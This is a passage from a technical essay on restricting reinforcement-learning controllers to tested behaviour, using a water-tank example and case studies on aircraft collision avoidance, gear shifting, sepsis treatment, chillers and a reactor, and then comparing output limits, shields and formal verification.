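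Confidence bounds matter because a small number of trials can make a monitor look better than it is. If a monitor misses 5 of 100 untested combinations, the measured miss rate is 5%, but the 95% upper bound is about 10%. In the earlier example, the tank could then have an unnoticed excursion every week instead of every two weeks. To limit unnoticed excursions to one a year, engineers would need a miss rate below about 0.19%. By the 3/n rule, they could show this with about 1,600 independent trials without a miss, which is feasible on a test bench. This holds only if the trials resemble the exits that occur in use.

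The fallback needs even more trials. With the same figures, the monitor correctly blocks about 500 proposals a year. If each leads to a separate handover and the fallback fails in 1% of them, the tank has about five failures a year. Reducing this to one failure in ten years requires a failure rate below 1 in 5,000, which takes about 15,000 trials without a failure to show. At an hour each, these would take about 21 months on the real tank. Engineers will therefore probably need a simulator with a known error or a proof based on the physics of the tank. If they can show, for example, that a fully open valve drains more water than the inlet pipe can deliver, they need physical trials mainly to confirm the two flow rates and the time the valve takes to open.

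## Systems that keep to tested, verified or recorded behaviour

Several existing systems limit a learned policy to behaviour that somebody has checked or recorded, or at least try to show that its behaviour is acceptable. None is a complete restricted controller. They deal with very different plants, including human patients, but we can ask the same questions about each.

| System | What people checked | What enforces the limit | What happens outside it | What researchers measured |
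|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Every entry in a reference table | A list of the network's mistakes | A stored command replaces the network's | Agreement with the table, memory, speed |
| Gear shifting | A small table made from the network | The table replaces the network | Nothing is outside, because every state has an entry | Fuel economy and speed errors in simulation |
| Sepsis treatment | Doses in hospital records | A minimum count during training | The software never recommends the dose | Survival, estimated from old records |
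| Chillers | Fixed limits on commands | A filter that also uses predictions | The software discards the command | Energy use in real buildings |
| Nuclear reactor | Eight simulated scenarios | Nothing during operation | The network stays in control | Passes, failures and scores in simulation |

### A network with a list of its mistakes

The neural networks that imitate the command tables of ACAS Xu and related collision avoidance systems sometimes give a different command from the tables. A safety net is a list of the states in which this happens, with the table's command for each.

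*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these, built at the German Aerospace Center using simplified, open-source versions of the aircraft systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. The researchers trained networks on the complete table, without holding back test data as engineers normally do, because the networks were meant to memorise the table. They then ran the networks on every entry and stored a list of the entries that the networks got wrong. In operation, the program rounds the measured state to the nearest entry and looks for it in the list. If the entry is there, the program gives the stored command. Otherwise it gives the network's command.

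| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| States in the table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Entries in the list of mistakes | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system gives the table's command for every entry, however poor the network is, because a worse network only makes the list longer. On a desktop processor, it produces a command in less than 50 microseconds on average, and the aircraft needs only one command a second.

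The saving in memory is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals of 4.76 and 222.83 MiB with the 4,096 MiB or more that a full ACAS X table needs, but their simplified systems have far fewer states. Storing the table's command for each state in a fixed order, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB for the turning system and about 35 MiB for the climbing system, less than the safety nets take. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the larger safety net to about 20 MiB, but warn that a version for the real aircraft systems would be considerably larger.

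Engineers have tested every entry here, so a list of the bad entries contains the same information as a list of the good ones, and they can store whichever is shorter. The shield that Imrie and colleagues suggest installing after a crash resembles a list of bad entries, but it lets untested combinations through.

They can check every entry only because they know the correct answer for each one. This is very rare in reinforcement learning, where engineers usually train a network because nobody has a table of correct answers. If they already knew the right valve setting for all 200 states of the tank, they could store the settings and would not need to train a network. Without a reference, testers have to try an action and watch what the plant does, which raises the earlier questions of how many trials are enough and how long to watch. The safety net's fallback is also perfect by this standard,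 since the stored command is correct by definition.

"Correct" means only that the command matches the table. The collisions that Bak and Tran found in closed loop occurred with compressed networks. A safety net would prevent any collisions caused by compression, but any caused by the table itself would still occur.

### Checking points and checking boxes

An aircraft in flight will hardly ever be in exactly one of the listed states. The turning system's table has 41 values for the direction to the other aircraft, spread over a full circle, so they are 9 degrees apart on average. If they are evenly spaced, rounding to the nearest value can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. This shifts the other aircraft's assumed position sideways by up to about 4,400 feet at the table's greatest distance of 56,000 feet, and by up to about 390 feet at 5,000 feet.

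Rounding ensures that the network never receives an unchecked input. Without it, a network that gives the right command at 0 and 9 degrees could command a turn in the wrong direction at 5 degrees. But neither rounding nor the checks at each point show that the command for 9 degrees is also right at 5. Showing that requires further evidence, such as a limit on how quickly the safety margin can change.

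Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net, published by Damour, De Grancey and colleagues in 2021, that checked boxes instead of points. A box contains all the states between neighbouring values in the table. For each box, a verification program calculated which commands the network could give anywhere inside it. If all of them were consistent with the table, the network was allowed to handle the box. Otherwise, the table's entries went into the list. The program first tried a fast approximate method, then used slower, exact methods on the boxes that were still undecided.

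For the tank, a point check would run the network at 120 and 130 cm, while a box check would prove that it gives an acceptable valve setting at every level in between. The box check therefore covers much more of the network's behaviour, and the controller doesn't need to round its inputs. The box check still relies on the table's commands being suitable throughout the box.

The stronger check covered much less of the system. Damour and colleagues fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only one value of the time variable, which left three dimensions and 304,000 boxes. Their two best networks agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. The networks took up about 122 and 218 MB, while their lists of exceptions took up only 162 and 39 kB. A box goes into the list if the network is wrong anywhere inside it, so box checks tend to find more exceptions than point checks.

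Rounding may also change the behaviour that engineers wanted to copy. Christensen and colleagues say the original tables interpolate between neighbouring entries, but *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes ACAS Xu as using the nearest entry. If the original does interpolate, a safety net can match it at every entry and still give a different command between entries.

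### Where the networks were wrong

A figure such as 97.77% does not show which states make up the remaining 2.23%. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 older ACAS Xu networks with the tables, separating states in which the aircraft should do nothing from those in which it should turn.

| Network | Agreement where no turn is necessary | Agreement where the aircraft must turn |
|---|---|---|
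| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

The networks did worst where a mistake is most dangerous. Boniol and colleagues explain that the states without a turn form large, uniform regions, which are easy to learn, whereas the right turn can change within a small distance. An average conceals this. If 95% of all states required no turn, the first network would agree with the table about 96% of the time and still be wrong in more than two-fifths of the states that require one. (Some of the disagreement may come from different versions of the tables, since these tables have ten values of the time variable and the 45 networks cover only nine.)

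Coverage weighted by real use has the same weakness, because the fallback controller may still handle nearly all the difficult cases even if the policy is in control 99% of the time.

Boniol and colleagues replace the network with a diagram built from the table. They write each state as 30 binary digits and turn the table into yes-or-no questions about the digits, with a separate starting point for each of the five commands. They merge branches that would continue in the same way. One table covers nearly 90 million states, and its diagram has 483,638 questions, or one for about 186 states. Checking whether a particular command applies takes at most 30 questions, so finding the right one of the five takes at most 150. The result always matches the table. Engineers can also use the diagram to check a safety rule for all the states at once, and get an exact counterexample if the rule fails.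 Anyone with a complete and correct table seems to have little reason to prefer a network with a list of exceptions, unless the diagram is too large or too slow.

### Turning a network into a table

Engineers who have no reference table can make one from the network. *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering* (Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this for a car's automatic transmission, where the network chose a gear from the car's speed, engine speed and accelerator position. The controller had to be in a form that engineers could inspect and test because ISO 26262, the international standard for car software, does not account for machine learning.

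They ran the trained network on a million states, using 100 values of each variable, and fitted a decision tree to its choices. Each question in the tree compares one variable with a threshold, and these thresholds become the rows and columns of the table. If variable i has N<sub>i</sub> thresholds, the number of entries is

$$S = \prod_i (N_i + 1).$$

The smallest successful tree had two thresholds for the car's speed, four for the engine's speed and one for the pedal, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries. Laflamme and colleagues compared it with the network and with an existing controller tuned for fuel economy, on the simulated drive they had used for training. They counted a fault whenever the car's speed left the permitted range for more than a second, and a drive may have up to ten faults.

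| Controller | Miles per gallon | Speed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 46.50 | 8 |
| Table with 30 entries | 40.88 | 0 |
| Existing controller | 38.76 | 8 |

The table kept only about 27% of the network's improvement in fuel economy, although it followed the required speed better. Larger trees did better, and trees with about nine levels of questions reliably matched their networks, but larger trees produce larger tables.

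Laflamme and colleagues found an apparent error by inspecting the table. When the car is going faster than about 40 km/h with the pedal less than halfway down, the table selects eighth gear at every engine speed except the highest, where it selects fifth. In the simulated drive, the car shifted down at that point, though it did not under the network or the existing controller. An engineer can change the entry to eighth gear and test the table again. Finding the same fault in a network's parameters would be practically impossible.

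The table also solves the problem with boundary tests. Adelard doubted that testers could rely on them for a network, because nobody knows where its commands change. The table's commands change only at the seven thresholds, so testers know where to test and can predict the gear for any state without running anything.

However, testing each entry once would not be enough, because an entry covers a range of states. The last column of the table applies to every speed above 39.54 km/h, and a gear that works well at 50 km/h may work badly at 130 km/h. The table makes the command predictable but not the car's response, so engineers still have to test several states for each entry or argue that the response changes gradually across the entry's range.

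The table also gives a gear for every state, including those that no test drive has reached, and never hands over to another controller. On ten other standard drives, small tables were generally less economical and less consistent than the networks, and all the learned controllers did worst on fast drives that differed most from the training drive. A monitor that restricted the table to the speeds and engine conditions that the tests covered would be easy to write.

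Tables suit this application because the policy uses only three variables. With 50 variables and a single threshold for each, the table would have 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>, entries. A table also cannot correct a poor choice of reward. The reward here left out comfort and wear, so the learned policies changed gear much more often than the existing controller. All the results come from simulation.

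### Doses that doctors had given before

Medical researchers cannot try out treatments on a patient the way engineers try valve settings on a tank, so they often restrict a policy to what doctors have already done. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Sepsis is an infection that has led to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the right doses.

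Komorowski and colleagues took 48 measurements for each patient in four-hour steps and sorted the results into 750 groups of similar patients, which served as the states. Five dose levels for each of the two treatments gave 25 actions, and therefore 18,750 state-action combinations. They restricted the policy to actions that doctors had often taken in that state by excluding transitions that occurred fewer than five times.

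A minimum of five records is very low for a safety argument. If five patients receive a dose and none is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 45%. But a much higher minimum would have left few choices, because the policy learned from 13,666 admissions with at most 18 steps each, an average of at most about 13 records per combination.

The count also measures only how often doctors gave a dose. Unlike the rule for K, it can leave a dose available even if all five patients who received it died, although the deaths should lower the policy's estimate of the dose's value. Doctors can see things that the 48 measurements leave out, so a dose may have worked because they gave it only to patients who looked strong enough. Similarly, the tank's operator may have chosen a valve setting because the sky was clearing.

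Komorowski and colleagues estimated the policy's results from the records of 79,073 other admissions at 128 hospitals. On a scale from −100 for death to +100 for survival, the median estimate was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give doses close to those the policy recommended. This may be partly because patients who respond normally to treatment are more likely both to receive typical doses and to survive.

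The estimate gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the policy's recommendations. A strict version would ignore a patient's record from the moment the doctor gave a different dose. Komorowski and colleagues therefore assumed that the policy follows its own recommendation 99% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 24 actions. If the remaining 1% is spread evenly across those actions, a single different dose divides a record's weight by about 2,400, other things being equal. The result then depends heavily on the few patients whose doctors agreed with the policy at nearly every step.

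The restriction applied to single doses and not to courses of treatment, so every recommended dose had a precedent but the treatment as a whole might not have had one. Patients in these records received vasopressors 17% of the time, but would have received them 30% of the time under the policy. The small tank had the same problem, since a series of tested actions led to a level that nobody had tested.

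*Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning* (Böck, Malle and colleagues, 2022) lists other researchers' objections to the long time steps, the model of how patients change from one state to another, and the difficulty of interpreting the policy. Komorowski and colleagues answered their critics in a working paper, *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Böck and colleagues shortened the steps to one hour and also restricted their policy to the actions available in each state. They too were short of data. When they split the records in half, the option that looked best in one half sometimes did not occur in the other. They reported a recovery rate more than 3% higher than the doctors', but their evaluation also relied on old records. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis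 treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) still described evaluation as a severe challenge for learned sepsis treatments in general.

The AI Clinician only makes recommendations, so a doctor is the fallback. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested how independent doctors' decisions are of an AI's recommendations. In the study, 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed for 16 patients on a computer. For some patients they saw the AI's recommendation, for some the recommendation with an explanation, and for some what other doctors had prescribed.

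The AI's recommendation moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed for the same patients without help. With an explanation, the shift was 85 ml. Explanations therefore had no additional influence, and how useful a doctor found them did not predict whether the doctor followed the advice. The experiment did not measure whether the AI's doses were better. Since the AI's advice changes what doctors do, they are not a fully independent check on it. Nagendran and colleagues also cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly rejected wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In 2023, the AI Clinician was being evaluated prospectively, on new patients instead of old records.

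### Chillers that tried something new

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane used the 62-variable controller to run the chillers at a university and a large commercial building. The variables had too many combinations to cover exhaustively, and the approach used was almost the opposite of restricting the controller to tested state-action combinations.

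Every five minutes, the program generated about 100,000 possible commands that satisfied 59 fixed limits, such as the permitted range of a temperature setting. Several neural networks then predicted how much energy each command would use and whether it would break any of 24 further limits on what the sensors should measure. The program kept a command only if

$$\mu_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(s,a) \le u,$$

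where μ<sub>c</sub> is the average prediction, σ<sub>c</sub> is the disagreement between the networks, u is the limit, and α determines how cautious the program is. Suppose the water must stay below 10 °C, the networks predict 9.4 °C on average with a disagreement of 0.4, and α is 2. The program discards the command, because 9.4 + 0.8 = 10.2.

The program normally chose the remaining command with the lowest energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement. Sometimes it explored instead and favoured commands with more disagreement, because the networks would learn the most from trying unfamiliar commands. It also retrained the networks every day. The restricted controller, in contrast, has a frozen policy and treats unfamiliarity as a reason to block a command.

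Luo and colleagues had good reason to explore, because their historical data came from an old controller whose fixed rules gave many of the same commands throughout. Networks trained on this data often predicted from the state alone, which worked well on the historical records but was useless for choosing between commands. The most useful data came from the new controller's varied behaviour.

The same problem would arise if engineers built K from the old controller's records. K would contain little except what the old controller already did, so a policy confined to it could save hardly any energy. Engineers would first have to test other commands. They could do this in a planned campaign and then freeze the policy, but the plant would have to run untested commands at some point.

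The new and old controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each change and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The new controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It broke the limits on sensor readings about as often as the old controller did, partly because people had set some of the limits too tightly.

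This is the only one of the five cases with measured savings on real equipment. It does not show how much of the saving depended on exploration, because three months was too short to compare different versions of the controller. It also doesn't show that exploration would be acceptable elsewhere, because here a small violation was tolerable, the building's management system checked commands and could change them before they reached the equipment, and the old controller was ready to take over. A controller could not learn this way in a plant where one bad command can cause a disaster.

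The chillers also show how quickly test results can go out of date. Deposits reduced the equipment's performance over months or years, and cleaning restored it at once. Sensor readings drifted, then jumped after recalibration. During the experiment, engineers also made several changes to the software that carried out the commands. Daily retraining could adapt to such changes, whereas the restricted controller would need new tests.

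### Eight stress tests for a reactor controller

*A Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable Explainable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control* (Ibrahim and Lim, 2025) proposes judging a learned controller by a fixed set of difficult scenarios. The network it tests sets the valve that lets steam into the turbine of a simulated nuclear plant, so that electrical output follows demand. The eight scenarios include a gradual and a sudden rise in demand, sensor noise, changing plant parameters, a series of faults, and a combination of these.

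A controller passes a scenario if it spends no time in an unsafe condition, lets the turbine exceed its normal speed by no more than 5%, follows demand closely enough, and keeps a combined measure of severity below a limit. Each scenario runs once, for ten minutes, with no randomness. Ibrahim and Lim report that the network passed all eight scenarios, while two conventional controllers failed in some of the most severe ones.

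Ibrahim and Lim present the lack of randomness as an advantage for licensing, because an inspector can repeat every run and get exactly the same result. That is useful for an audit, but repeating a deterministic run provides no more evidence about other conditions than running it once. If the scenarios were a random sample of real operation, eight passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. Even this weak bound does not apply, because they chose the scenarios to be difficult.

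The scenarios also resemble the training, which included most of the same kinds of disturbance, and Ibrahim and Lim tracked the network's progress on the fixed set. Good results therefore do not show whether the controller has learned to handle disturbances in general or only these particular ones.

Suppose we built K from the passes. Each run has 12,000 steps, so the eight runs contribute at most 96,000 state-action combinations. Their states lie along eight lines through the state space, because each state is very close to the one before it. In the scenario with a sudden change, demand rises by 24 MW after one minute. A rise of 20 or 30 MW, or the same rise with the valve in a different position, would take the plant along another line.

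Whether a pass also covers neighbouring lines depends on whether small differences grow or shrink during the run. If they grew by only 0.1% per step, they would be about 160,000 times larger by the end, and the pass would cover almost nothing else. If the controller and the plant made them shrink, one run could represent a wide region. Ibrahim and Lim show the network returning steadily to normal operation after a disturbance, which is encouraging, but a claim about the region would require the same result from many starting points or a proof.

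Their results suggest that the network may be less robust in conditions beyond the scenarios. When they repeated the scenarios at 80% power as a supplementary check, its average robustness score fell from about 0.95 to 0.78, below the 0.90 minimum their framework requires. They still describe the network as passing at both power levels.

The simulation leaves out much of what could go wrong. Ibrahim and Lim set the effect of temperature on the nuclear reaction to zero to isolate the controller's behaviour. In their published equations, the position of the steam valve does not affect the reactor's power or the fuel's temperature, so no valve command could have overheated the fuel. The unsafe conditions also include a grid frequency below 49 Hz, which would be a meaningful limit on a 50 Hz grid. The simulated grid runs at 60 Hz, and the median lowest frequency in the supplementary check was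 about 59 Hz for all three controllers.

Ibrahim and Lim acknowledge several of these gaps. They leave for future work more realistic physics, systematic variation of the plant's parameters, measures of how well the scenarios cover the possibilities, and a monitor for use during operation. They suggest that the monitor could fall back on the two conventional controllers. These controllers failed some of the hardest scenarios, so engineers would first have to find out whether they had failed on safety or only on performance.

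## What the restriction costs and what could replace it

In the reactor simulation, the network passed all eight scenarios, while the two conventional controllers failed some of the hardest. If engineers had left those hard scenarios out of the tests, the restriction would have replaced the better controller with a worse one. The main objection to the proposal is that people train a controller partly because it may cope with situations nobody wrote a rule for, and the restriction switches it off in those situations.

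### What is lost, and when

How much this matters depends on where the policy earns its advantage. Let c be the share of time that the plant spends in the tested region, and let g be the policy's average advantage over the fallback controller, inside or outside that region. Without the restriction, the total advantage is

$$c\,g_{\text{in}} + (1-c)\,g_{\text{out}}.$$

The restriction keeps the first term and gives up the second. If a chiller controller saves 10% of the energy in all conditions and the tested region covers 95% of operating time, the restricted controller still saves 9.5%. But if people bought the tank's policy to prevent floods, and floods happen only in untested storms, then g<sub>in</sub> is zero and the restriction removes the whole benefit.

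The objection is therefore weak when the gains come from fine adjustment in familiar conditions, as with energy or fuel savings, but very strong when people want the policy for emergencies. Even for fine adjustment, engineers first have to test commands that the old controller never gave, as the chiller example shows.

Emergencies are also the hardest conditions to include in the tested region. Adelard points out that plant faults and sensor failures make up a very small fraction of real operating data, although they are often when people rely most on the AI's safety function. However, the same shortage of data affects the policy's training, so the valve setting the monitor discards in a storm may be no better than the fallback's.

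One could even argue that nobody can ever show that the restriction makes the plant less safe. Engineers would need evidence that the policy does better than the fallback in untested states. They would have to test those states to get it, and if the policy passed, the states would enter K and the restriction would no longer apply there.

I think this argument fails because engineers can have good evidence about storms in general but little evidence about each combination. Suppose they simulate 200 storms, and the tank floods in 2 of them under the policy and in 20 under the fallback, so the policy is clearly better. The tank passes through different states in each storm, so hardly any combination reaches the required number of trials, and the monitor will block the policy in the next storm. With five storms a year, the restriction would cause about one additional flood every two years.

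Engineers who find such a result should first try to improve the fallback, perhaps by having it open the valve earlier. They could also lift the restriction in states where the fallback is certain to fail. If the tank will overflow under the fallback, letting the policy act cannot make an overflow more likely, although it might make the damage worse.

The restriction has a different drawback if the fallback is a person, who will get little practice between takeovers. With a weighted coverage of 99%, the operator controls the tank for about 88 hours a year, many of them in storms. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a companion to its study for the nuclear regulator, mentions a slow loss of safety skills as one of the wider risks of using AI. An operator who took over competently in the first year may do so less competently in the fifth, so the original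 handover tests will not remain good evidence without regular training.

### Growing the tested region in stages

The restriction does not have to stay as tight as it was on the first day. Engineers can extend K in stages:

1. They start with combinations around normal operation, where the safety margins are large and the fallback has shown that it can recover.
2. During operation, the monitor logs every proposal that it blocks. The log shows which untested combinations the policy would use most often, without letting it use them.
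3. Engineers choose a small batch of these at the edge of the tested region. The fallback must be able to recover from every state to which the batch could lead, even if an action turns out badly.
4. They try the batch in a simulator and then on the plant, with the fallback ready, and compare the measured safety margins with the predicted ones.
5. If the margins agree, they add the combinations that have enough clean trials and prune the set again. They also rerun earlier trials that passed through the added combinations, because the policy now acts there instead of the fallback.
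6. They release the new table as a separate version and observe it for a while before choosing the next batch.

Test pilots work in a similar way when they expand the flight envelope of a new aircraft, the range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres in which it may fly. They begin at moderate speeds and go faster in small steps. One danger is flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can destroy a wing within seconds. At each step, the crew disturbs the aircraft slightly and engineers measure how quickly the vibration dies away. They compare the result with their calculations and estimate what will happen at the next speed. If the vibration dies away too slowly, the crew does not fly faster.

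The most useful lesson for the tank is to record how far below the rim the water peaks in each trial, not only whether the trial passes. Suppose engineers want to add the heaviest inflow, band 10. In trials starting from level bands 10, 11 and 12, the water peaks 30, 22 and 14 cm below the rim. The trend suggests 6 cm for level band 13. If the fallback needs 11 cm to take over in time, as in the earlier calculation, the engineers should stop at level band 12, even though every trial so far has passed.

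The precedent has limits, because a flight envelope has only a few dimensions, engineers have good physical models of the aircraft, and the vibration usually gives some warning. A network's commands may change abruptly between two steps of the expansion, so the region may have gaps in which the monitor blocks the policy.

Another limit is time. If band 10 occurs for 20 hours a year and engineers want 1,000 one-hour trials in each of the ten states from level band 3 to 12, they will have to wait 500 years for enough storms. They can shorten this only by pumping in water, by using a simulator with a known error, or by extending results from other states on physical grounds. Engineers can therefore quickly extend the tested region to conditions they can create, but only very slowly to the emergencies that worried the critics.

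Adelard's *Route Map* proposes a different kind of staged growth, in which the nuclear industry would begin with applications that pose minimal safety risk, such as predicting maintenance, and move towards safety-critical ones as it gains experience. Adelard recommends developing methods for systems with limited control, such as those that operate a single actuator, before attempting full autonomy. The tank's valve would be a sensible early case by that standard, unlike an aircraft or a whole reactor.

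### How long a test stays valid

This testing produces evidence about one network, one plant and one period. Retraining the network may change its command in any state, including states unrelated to the reason for retraining. Adelard notes that even reordering the training data can significantly change the resulting model.

Some old results remain useful after retraining. A trial of valve setting 4 in a particular state shows how the tank responds in the next minute, whichever network chose the setting. What happened during the following hour depended on the policy's later commands, so that part of the evidence no longer applies. Engineers who expect to retrain should therefore consider building K from single-step trials and then pruning it. The resulting set remains closed under the dynamics whatever network they install, provided their list of possible next states is complete.

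The monitor may still block the new network in more states than the old one. If the new network outputs the tested setting in only 100 of the 144 tested states, the monitor blocks it in the other 44, and state coverage falls from 72% to 50%. Failure rates for complete runs also no longer apply, because the new network may spend much more time in combinations with few trials. Adelard's demand for complete revalidation is therefore right for claims about how the whole controller performs, but stricter than necessary for evidence about how the plant responds to a single command.

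A frozen policy avoids these problems, but the plant does not stay frozen. For gradual wear, engineers can calculate an expiry date. Suppose a trial had a safety margin m, engineers want to keep a reserve r, and wear reduces the margin by at most w a month. The result is valid for

$$T = \frac{m-r}{w}$$

months. With a margin of 12 cm, a reserve of 3 cm and wear that costs at most half a centimetre a month, that is 18 months. A trial with a margin of 5 cm expires after four. This does not cover sudden damage, such as a stone in the valve, for which the monitor needs to compare the tank's actual response with the expected one.

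Sensor drift leaves the tank's response unchanged but makes the monitor look up the wrong state. Recalibrating the sensor makes the old results usable again, unless the sensor had already drifted during the trials. In that case, recalibration makes them unusable, because the trials were run at slightly different water levels from those in the table.

| Change | What still holds | What engineers must repeat |
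|---|---|---|
| Retraining the policy | The plant's response to each tested command | Longer trials, complete runs, coverage and handovers |
| Wear | Results with enough margin left | Trials whose margin has run out, and a sample of the others |
| Sensor drift, then recalibration | Results obtained with an accurate sensor | Trials obtained with the drifted sensor, and checks of the monitor |
| A new valve, pump or pipe | Only results that the new part cannot affect | All other trials, including those of the fallback |
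| A different pattern of inflow | The valve's immediate effect at a given inflow | The list of next states, pruning, longer trials, coverage and complete runs |
| A new monitor or fallback controller | The plant's response to each tested command | Boundary tests, handovers, longer trials and complete runs |

The change in inflow is easy to overlook because nobody has touched the equipment. Adelard warns that claims about an AI component's performance depend on how often each input occurs, as well as on the range of inputs permitted. If a new housing estate sends more rainwater to the tank, heavy inflows may become ten times as common while every reading stays within its old limits.

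Regular sampling can reveal unnoticed changes. Suppose engineers repeat the trials for 60 of the 144 table entries, chosen at random, and find the original response each time. If one trial is enough to reveal a change, they can be 95% confident that no more than five entries in the table have changed. Sampling therefore helps detect gradual wear, which usually affects many entries, but up to five undetected changes could still include the one that floods the tank.

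Adelard suggests considering during development how much effort it will take to maintain the justification, since maintaining it may be feasible only where engineers expect very few changes. For a restricted controller, the first calculation of what the policy will save should include an estimate of the yearly retesting.

### Limiting the outputs

The simplest alternative is to limit the policy's outputs to a range in which every command is safe. The limit can be a line of conventional software that caps a command, or a physical stop that prevents a valve from opening too far. Nobody then needs to recognise familiar states or judge whether a command is correct.

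A fixed range of valve settings would not keep the tank safe, because closing the valve is dangerous when the tank is nearly full and opening it is dangerous when the tank is nearly empty. The policy could instead choose a target water level between 80 and 120 cm, while a hand-written rule moves the valve. If engineers have proved that this rule keeps the water between 50 and 150 cm however the target moves within its range, then every sequence of targets is safe in a tank two metres deep.

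The proof must cover sequences of targets, because rapid switching between 80 and 120 cm can make the water swing even if each target is harmless alone. It must also cover all inflows that can occur. Adelard considers such demonstrations feasible only for simple outputs or plants with physical constraints. If the controller changes several settings at once, all combinations must be safe.

Where it works, this method is better than restriction to tested combinations. The policy may act in situations that nobody has tested, so it can lower the target before a storm because of a pattern it learned. Retraining the policy does not affect the safety argument. Adelard observes that a random number generator with the same limits would be just as safe, so engineers still have to show that the policy is useful. That requires ordinary performance tests, in which a mistake reduces efficiency but does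 not cause a flood.

### Computing a shield from a model

If no fixed range is safe, engineers can calculate which actions are safe in each state. A shield does this with a model of the plant. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of guarantee, absolute and probabilistic.

For an absolute guarantee, the calculation assumes the worst about the surroundings. It starts with a list of unsafe states, such as an overflowing tank. It then adds every state from which the inflow could force the tank into a listed state whatever the valve does, and repeats this until the list stops growing. The shield permits an action only if it keeps the tank out of the listed states for every possible inflow. The procedure resembles the pruning of K, but it starts with everything the model describes, so it can permit a valve setting that nobody has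 tried.

An opponent who always chooses the worst inflow may leave hardly any permitted actions. A probabilistic shield instead permits an action if the risk of reaching an unsafe state within h steps is at most ε, assuming that the controller acts as safely as possible afterwards. The assumption matters more than it seems. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps, a safe action, and a risky one that fails 10% of the time. The limit on the total risk is also 10%. At every step the shield permits the risky action, because the controller could still choose the safe one from then on. A policy that takes the risky action every time fails with probability

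$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%.$$

The shield limits the risk at each decision but not over the whole run. For a tank whose controller makes 525,600 decisions a year, engineers would have to add a separate limit on the total risk.

Könighofer and colleagues also simulated a delivery drone among buildings, with a 5% chance that the wind would push it off course. They looked 20 steps ahead and set ε to 0, 3% or 5%. Lower limits led to fewer collisions during training. With ε at zero, the drone learned to make a long detour around the buildings and earned less reward in the end. With 3% or 5%, it learned faster and earned more than with no shield. This suggests that a moderate restriction can help a policy during training, while a very strict one reduces performance. Restricting a policy only after it has been frozen cannot provide that training benefit.

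The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the model leaves out the second inlet, the shield will permit actions that are unsafe when that inlet opens. The model can also be too large to check. Current methods can handle billions of states, but the chiller's 50 state variables, with only two bands each, give about a million billion. Engineers can often reduce this number by leaving out variables that do not affect safety. The tank has only 1,000 combinations, which a computer could check almost instantly.

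A shield is therefore preferable when engineers know the physics well and only a few variables matter for safety, whereas testing is preferable when they can run trials on the plant but can't model it well, for instance because deposits change the flow unpredictably. Trials can also show whether the shield's model predicts correctly, and a checked model can extend the tested region to combinations between the trials.

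### Analysing the network together with the plant

A shield ignores how the policy works and corrects its commands. Formal analysis instead tries to prove that the unmodified network keeps the plant safe. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed an early method for controllers whose equipment sometimes fails. It requires the network itself, an exact model of the plant, and the probability of each fault. The probability of failure within k steps follows from the probabilities for k − 1 steps:

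$$P_k(s) = \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s)\,P_{k-1}(s').$$

It is 1 in any failed state, and P<sub>0</sub> is zero in all others. Take the tank with five levels and a policy that closes the valve at level 3 and opens it at level 4. Suppose that closing the valve has a 0.001 probability of raising the water by two levels instead of one, which makes the tank overflow. Starting at level 3, the policy closes the valve five times in ten steps, so the probability of an overflow is 1 − 0.999<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.5%.

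A real water level can take infinitely many values, so Bacci and Parker work with intervals. They split each interval wherever the network changes its command, then calculate a range that contains every level the plant could reach next. Because these ranges may be too wide but never too narrow, the final probability is an upper bound. The bound also covers all the levels between test points, which separate trials can't do without an assumption, however many are run. They tried the method on two standard problems, a pole on a cart and a pendulum.

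These are small plants, and the need for an exact model is a serious limitation. The 2024 method for aircraft networks gives a stronger result, safety for unlimited time, but it also starts from equations for how the aircraft move. After retraining, engineers have to repeat the whole analysis, although this takes computer time rather than months of physical trials.

If the proof succeeds for all operating conditions, engineers no longer need to restrict the policy to tested combinations. If it succeeds only for some, the monitor can confine the policy to those, and the fallback takes over elsewhere. The only change to the restricted controller is then that states are included because the proof covers them rather than because they were tested.

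### Making the policy readable

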